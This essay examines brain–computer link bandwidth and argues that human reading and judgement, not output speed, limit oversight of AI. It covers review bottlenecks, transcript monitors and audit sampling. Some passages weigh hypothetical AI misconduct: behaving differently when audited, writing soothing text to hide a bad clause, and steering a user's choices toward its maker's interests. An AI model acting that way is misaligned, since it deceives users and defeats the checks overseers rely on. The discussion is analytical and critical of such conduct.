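Even if the claim is true, the twins' case is little evidence about speed. Krista's answer of "robin" when the toy was a turkey suggests that she got as far as "bird". If the toy could have been any of eight kinds of thing, that is three bits of information. Nobody timed the answers, so we can't calculate a rate. The figure of 10 million bits per second in MIT Technology Review is for information leaving an eye, and nobody has measured how much passes between the girls.

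The place where the twins' brains join also affects what Krista could receive from Tatiana. On Cochrane's account, signals from Tatiana's eyes would enter Krista's visual system at an early stage, and Krista's cortex would have to interpret them just as it interprets signals from her own eyes. She would have a second pair of eyes, which is the case Bostrom's objection covers, rather than access to meanings Tatiana's brain had already worked out.

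Extra input may even be a burden. The family told Dominus that "tuning in" to each other seemed to tire the girls, and she thought their brains might be learning to filter out the extra input. When Krista ate a piece of chicken at dinner, Tatiana called it "too yucky" and began to cry.

One family story bears on whether the girls shared thoughts. Relatives said the girls would sometimes get up without a word and walk to a cup, which Tatiana would hand to Krista to drink from. Dominus never saw this happen. Even if it did, it is weak evidence that a thought passed between them, because Tatiana may have felt her sister's thirst or noticed which way she was leaning.

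### What stimulation has delivered so far

Experiments that stimulate the brain's visual areas have delivered information much more slowly than eyes do. Researchers usually apply current to a blind person's visual cortex to produce phosphenes, small spots of light that the person sees, and try to arrange them into shapes.

*Clinical Progress and Optimization of Information Processing in Artificial Visual Prostheses* describes a reading test by Brindley and colleagues, in which a completely blind volunteer managed 8.5 characters a minute at best. At one bit per character, that is

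8.5 characters / 60 s × 1 bit = 0.14 bits/s

An ordinary reader, at 238 words a minute, is 140 times faster than the volunteer. If the volunteer couldn't guess any letters from the ones before, each letter would count for up to 4.7 bits and the rate would rise to as much as 0.67 bits per second.

Later devices have not always done better. The same review describes a blind volunteer who had 96 electrodes in the visual cortex for six months and could recognise only the letters I, L, C, V and O. Each choice among five equally likely letters conveys at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. Monkeys with 1,024 electrodes recognised simple shapes and letters.

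One improvement came from stimulating fewer electrodes at a time. Researchers had assumed that phosphenes lit together would combine like pixels on a screen to form letters. According to *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects*, people can't interpret letters when all the electrodes fire at once, but can identify simple forms when the electrodes fire one after another. Although the simulation predicted where each phosphene should appear without any electrical interference between electrodes, its letters were also unreadable until it drew them in sequence. The researchers concluded that the main difficulty is grouping the dots into a shape.

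Daniel Yoshor of the University of Pennsylvania, whose group tested the method in sighted and blind people, describes it as tracing a shape on the surface of the visual cortex (*Abstracts from the Fourth Bioelectronic Medicine Summit*). It is like drawing a letter on someone's palm with a fingertip. The group's 2020 paper, with Michael Beauchamp as first author, reported that blind participants recognised up to 86 forms a minute. That is 3.3 bits per second if there were five possible forms, and it would be 6.7 with all 26 letters. Both rates are well above 0.14 bits per second but still below reading or listening.

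These results are a poor guide to the limits of writing into the brain, because the devices are crude and better ones will deliver clearer images. But they do show that the amount of stimulation is a weak indicator of what a person takes in. People could recognise a letter when the electrodes fired in turn, but not when the same electrodes fired together.

Touch implants are at a similar stage. In *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation*, three men with paralysed arms and legs adjusted the stimulation of their own brains until it felt right for each of several virtual objects. They could later match the sensations to the objects more often than chance without visual cues, though they confused objects that would feel alike. The experiment did not test how quickly they could do this, so it gives no basis for a rate. As an illustration, a person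 who took two seconds to pick correctly among eight objects would be taking in 1.5 bits per second.

### A lifetime in four gigabytes

Zheng and Meister use the ten-bit rate to estimate how much a person could learn in a lifetime. Someone who took in ten bits every second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire

10 bits/s × 3.2 billion s = 32 billion bits

or just under 4 gigabytes. They describe this as the pace of a champion card memoriser, but at the champion's actual 17.7 bits per second the total would be 7 gigabytes. They add at most 0.8 gigabytes for whatever the genome specifies about the brain.

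The brain seems to have room for far more information than this. It has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and the strength of each can hold about 5 bits. Zheng and Meister put the total at about 50 terabytes, roughly 10,000 times what a person could take in over a lifetime, but they call that figure a vast overestimate because many patterns of connection wouldn't make a working brain.

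The obstacle to faster learning must lie in turning incoming data into lasting memories. The brain has room to store more, and a link running at a megabit per second could send it a century's learning in less than nine hours. The eye can already receive data much faster than that, yet nobody learns at such a pace by looking at a screen.

The obvious objection to Zheng and Meister's limit of four gigabytes in a century is that people learn a great deal without noticing. Xie and Alanwar repeat an estimate by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes, or a million gigabytes, through the eyes. If the child's brain kept only one part in 10,000, it would already hold 100 gigabytes, 25 times that limit.

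Their reply begins with the kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains would have needed only about two bits to record the change in the angles they saw. They argue that other general features of the visual world, such as its range of colours or the fineness of its detail, would also take only a few bits each. These features are much the same everywhere in a scene, so the brain can apply one setting across the whole field of view instead of learning them separately for each part. The retina appears to work this way. It has millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and a change in the level of a single chemical, dopamine, can adjust connections throughout it.

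This is a good answer for general features, but people also learn particular things without trying, such as faces, voices and the way to the shops, and these can't share a single setting. They may still fit within the limit, because each takes fewer bits than it seems to. Someone who could pick each of 10,000 faces out from everyone alive would need about 33 bits per face, or 330,000 in all, which would take about nine hours to learn at ten bits per second.

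Language fits too. Xie and Alanwar report that a 20-year-old has encountered 30 million to 400 million words. At five bits a word, remembering every one would take 19 to 250 megabytes.

Physical skills are harder to fit into the estimate. The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who disputed the ten-bit figure, argue that unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. A cyclist may know a great deal about balance that she could never put into words, and nobody knows how many bits it takes to store that knowledge. Four gigabytes is therefore a reasonable ceiling for what a person could learn by paying attention, but not for everything her brain picks up.

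## Whether a faster link would close the gap with AI

Suppose engineers built a perfect link that sent a message the instant its user had composed it. A manager thinks for 60 seconds about whether to accept an offer, then takes 5 seconds to dictate her answer. The link would save her the 5 seconds, making her 65/60 = 1.08 times as fast. An AI that was 100 times as fast as her would still be 92 times as fast.

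### What an instant link would save

Computer designers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share s of a job stays at human speed and the rest becomes k times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

However fast the link is, it can't speed up the whole task by more than a factor of 1/s, where s is the share of the time spent thinking. The manager spends 60 of her 65 seconds thinking, so s is 0.92 and the limit is 1.08. A link ten times as fast as dictation would already make her 1.07 times as fast.

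Tasks that consist mostly of sending information could gain far more. The times in the table are illustrative, except for the text message, which is based on the usual phone typing speed of 36 words a minute.

| Task | Thinking | Sending | Most an instant link could gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approving a plan with one click | 60 s | 1 s | 1.02 times |
| Dictating a decision | 60 s | 5 s | 1.08 times |
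| Texting a friend 12 words | 10 s | 20 s | 3 times |
| Helping a police artist draw a face | 30 s | 15 min | 31 times |

Even these figures may overstate the benefit of a faster link, because they assume that people finish thinking before they start sending. If someone dictates a 400-word letter in two and a half minutes, all that time counts as transmission, even if she chooses each phrase while saying the one before. A faster link couldn't send words she hasn't yet chosen.

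Amdahl's law applies to a fixed job, but a faster link might change which jobs people do. A question that takes 2 seconds to think of and 8 to type may not seem worth asking. With an instant link, someone could ask five such questions in the time one takes now, which would help people who work with an AI all day.

Advocates could also say that communication will matter more once AI does most of the work. Suppose a report used to take a consultant 40 hours. An AI now writes it almost at once, and she spends 10 minutes deciding what she wants, 2 dictating instructions and 18 reading the result. Handing over the work has made her 80 times as fast without an implant. An instant output link would cut the half-hour to 28 minutes, making her 1.07 times as fast again. An input link that let her read at 400 words a minute, which might be possible if it skipped word recognition, would cut the half-hour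 to about 23 minutes, making her 1.32 times as fast. Musk stresses output, but in this kind of work faster input would save more time.

### Reading against writing

Language models write at different speeds depending on the model and the hardware. At four characters per token and five per word, a model that writes 100 tokens a second produces 80 words a second, or 4,800 a minute. That is about 20 times as fast as a person reads, at about 238 words a minute. The 400-word-a-minute implant would reduce the ratio to 12.

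Running many copies of an AI widens the gap. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Agents spend much of their time waiting for programs to run, but if each wrote for only a tenth of the time, at 100 tokens a second, reading everything would take about 60,000 people working without a break, or 36,000 with the implants.

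Nobody needs to read most of that output, so it is more useful to ask how much a person can safely leave unread. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) discusses this question for academic publishing, where one author with an AI can now produce a larger number of plausible papers in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. Kostakos expects that AI will eventually both write and review the papers, and proposes that human reviewers mostly ignore the prose. Kostakos supports the prediction with argument rather than a count of papers, but the proposal is sensible because it leaves reviewers time for what the writing can't show.

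### People as the slow step

The most detailed evidence comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it joins the main version.

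Developers took up AI tools in different months. The study compared each developer's output before and after, and used developers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months to account for company-wide trends. Its main estimate is that by April 2026, AI had raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been. The unadjusted average rose from 21 to 44 pull requests a month per developer, and the company's total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level because the number of active developers also rose.

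Reviewing didn't keep pace.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She lacked time to read and judge the code, and an implant that sent these approvals instantly would have saved her almost none, because each takes only a click or two to send.

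He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools. The tools were not assigned at random, and two stricter methods gave smaller estimates of the gain. The shift in reviewing is a trend at one company, so AI may not have caused all of it. Part of it also came from the company's decision, late in the study, to let AI approve some changes by itself.

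The lighter checking did no obvious harm. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The study is good evidence that human review falls behind when code takes little effort to write, but it doesn't establish how useful that review was.

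Anthropic describes the same problem in its own work. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Human review has become a new bottleneck, which Anthropic explains by Amdahl's law.

These are Anthropic's own figures about its own product. The company acknowledges that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as without AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample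 size and the framing of its questions.

Boris Cherny of Anthropic said the company had responded to the review bottleneck with a team of Claude instances, according to Fortune (2026). This may not be worse than human review. Anthropic calculated that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past its engineers and caused incidents on its website.

In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint explains that, on the scale Anthropic used, an AI leads when it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The company based the estimate on Slack messages and other internal records. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, it acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using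 AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

The same announcement shows how few agent transcripts people review. One automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and another reviews the records afterwards. The second monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 to people. BusinessToday puts the flagged share at one or two per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore see about one in every one to two million through this process, though they presumably read others in their own work.

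The slow pace of human work may also limit how quickly AI improves. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) modelled when AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. Better AI makes research more productive, which leads to better AI, but new ideas also become harder to find. They calculated that this loop would sustain itself if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point since coding agents arrived is 9 per cent, and they think it has been rising.

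The paper lists human labour among the inputs that could hold the loop back. If AI can do everything in a research project except choose which experiments are worth running, and that choice takes a tenth of the time, even infinitely fast AI can speed up the project only tenfold. The 9 per cent estimate is weak because it relies on reported figures for how much AI speeds up engineers. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

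When its people are too slow, a company can speed them up or stop waiting for them, and both companies here have often stopped waiting. Musk's worry that an AI would act alone if its owner was "too slow to talk to" therefore describes something real, but the delay comes mainly from reading and judging, which his output link wouldn't speed up.

### Directing a lot with a few bits

People can stay in control even if their output is slow. A chief executive who says "close the Leeds factory" conveys about 20 bits, at five bits per word, and may set hundreds of people to work for months. She can do this because her staff already know what closing a factory involves.

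People already direct AI in this way. In April 2026 one Anthropic engineer oversaw Claude while it shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors. The engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem, roughly whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time. However, the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models. People needed to make only a few choices to direct the work,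 but they couldn't judge from the score alone whether the method would be useful elsewhere.

A person who thinks more slowly than an AI would mostly have trouble checking its work. Some results are easy to check however much work went into them, because a program can test whether code runs or a proof is valid. A business plan or a medical recommendation is harder to check, since judging it may take nearly as much knowledge as writing it.

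Random checks help, and they don't require the person to keep up with the AI. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends skipping review of a kind of task only after about 3/q clean audits, where q is the highest error rate one would accept. If that rate is 1 per cent, it takes 300 audits. The reason is that if one draft in a hundred were faulty, 300 drafts picked at random would all be clean only about 5 per cent of the time:

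0.99^300 = 0.05

The number of audits needed is the same whether the AI has written a thousand drafts or a million. At five minutes each, 300 audits take 25 hours. But if a mistake is so serious that only one in a million drafts is acceptable, the rule requires 3 million audits, which take about 250,000 hours. Slow people can therefore control common errors by sampling, but not rare disasters. Sampling also fails if the AI behaves differently when it expects an audit, or if the auditor can't recognise a mistake.

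*Counting the Bandages* also tested what happens when reviewers trust an AI too much. The reviewers appear to have been AI models themselves, so people might behave differently. Thirty per cent of the drafts were wrong. When told that the error rate was 3 per cent, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. When told the true rate, they always looked something up and no wrong figure got through. Every reviewer who looked up a line that exposed the mistake corrected it.

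In that experiment the harm came from misplaced trust, and accurately reporting the error rate prevented it. The rate takes only a few bits to convey, so an ordinary screen would work as well as an implant.

### Signals a person didn't choose to send

An implant might still help an AI understand what its user wants without waiting for her to say it. Jiang expects wide recordings of her brain to pick up fatigue, mood, error signals and what she is paying attention to. He compares such an implant to a side-channel probe. In computer security, a side channel is a by-product of a machine's work, such as its power use, from which an attacker may learn a secret.

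Suppose a woman takes about 4 minutes to read an AI's draft of a 1,000-word letter and objects to one word in 20. If she stopped for 3 seconds to mark each objection, the 50 marks would add two and a half minutes. An implant that detected each objection as she read would save that time and make her about 1.6 times as fast. It would convey at most 0.29 bits per word, or about 1.1 bits per second, but it would do so without interrupting her reading.

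This is a better case for implants in healthy people than faster dictation is, though it assumes that the detector is perfect and that her objections are quick reactions. If she has to think for ten seconds about whether a promise in the letter is wise, the implant saves only the time she would spend marking it.

A reaction is also weaker evidence of what someone wants than a decision is. A man on a diet may react strongly to a picture of cake and still want the AI to order salad. Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target, would apply here too. An AI that aimed to provoke fewer objections could learn to write better letters, but it could also learn to write soothing ones that keep people from noticing a bad clause.

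How much consent an AI needs should depend on what it does with a signal. If it rewrites a sentence that confused the user, general permission is enough, because she will see the new version and can reject it. If it sends a letter or pays a bill, she needs to approve that particular act, as in Jiang's confirmation step.

General permission is also a problem. Jiang notes that software might identify an emotion or preference before the user is willing to express it publicly. A user can hardly have agreed to reveal a preference she hadn't noticed. An employer who supplied the implants might also learn which staff were bored or looking for another job. Meaningful consent would have to cover which signals the device reads, what the AI infers from them and who else receives the results, and the user would have to be able to withdraw it.

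Confirming requests also uses the slow human channel. If an AI asked for approval 500 times a day and each request took 10 seconds, she would spend about 83 minutes a day answering. She would probably start approving without reading, much as the software reviewers did.

A two-way link creates a worse problem, because a device that can write into the brain might produce the feeling of approval that it then reads. One partial safeguard, which would make use of the body's slowness, is to require approval after a delay and through a channel the AI can't operate, such as a spoken word or a physical button. But the device could still induce a feeling that leads the user to press the button.

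### Who decides when the AI does the thinking

Musk hopes a merged person would still supply the will, with AI serving her as the cortex serves the limbic system. One way to test this is to ask whether the outcome would change if she wanted something different, and whether she would notice if it didn't.

Suppose an AI considers a million possible plans for a woman's business, shows her two and carries out the one she picks. Choosing one plan in a million takes about 20 bits. Her choice between the last two supplied one bit, and the AI supplied the other 19. If the AI narrowed the list according to what she cares about, all 20 bits reflect her wishes, and she is in charge in every way that matters to her. If it narrowed the list to suit the company that made it, she only approved someone else's decision. The link between her and the AI would be the same in both cases, and so would her experience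 of choosing, so we can't judge from the speed of the link who is in charge.

A defender of merger could answer that people already depend on thinking they can't inspect. Someone can recognise an old friend in a crowd without knowing how her brain did it, yet nobody doubts that she recognised him. If an AI layer were as reliable and as closely tied to her as her brain, it would be reasonable to call its conclusions hers.

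Nobody else can alter her ability to recognise faces overnight, but an AI layer would probably run at least partly on a company's computers and change whenever the company updated it. If its answers felt like her own thoughts, as Urban imagined, they would still feel that way after an update. She can doubt a separate AI, compare it with a rival or ask a friend about it, but a merged one would be harder to question. Merger could therefore weaken her control even while it made her feel more in command.

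Merging with AI can't give a person both full control and the speed of a machine. If an AI makes 1,000 decisions in a row at a tenth of a second each, it finishes in 100 seconds. If she needs 10 seconds to consider each decision before approving it, approving all of them takes nearly three hours.

| Decisions she approves | Total time |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100 s |
| 1 in 100 | 200 s |
| 1 in 10 | 1,100 s |
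| All | 10,100 s |

If she spends 1 of her 10 seconds clicking, an instant link would cut the second row to 190 seconds and the last to 9,100. A competitor who approved nothing would still finish in 100 seconds. The pressure to approve less would be strong, and just as strong for people with implants.

Having a person approve one in a hundred of an AI's decisions is a reasonable compromise if she sees the right one. If the AI chooses which decisions she sees, it controls much of the outcome. She could instead set a rule in advance, such as requiring her approval for every payment above £10,000. Typing that rule takes a minute, and a simple program outside the AI could enforce it.

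Whether human judgement still improves the result depends on the task. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course while working with Claude, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next move had been good, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. Both figures are uncertain because another copy of Claude did the judging and knew how each session turned out, but they suggest that a good human decision is still hard to beat.

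If AI becomes the better judge of every next step, overruling it will usually make the work worse. The person working with it would still have a reason to keep the power to overrule it, because being better at reaching a goal doesn't entitle the AI to choose the goal. Anthropic expects that if AI systems ever build their own successors, most human effort at the company will probably go into overseeing and verifying the AI's work. A faster link would help least with that kind of work.
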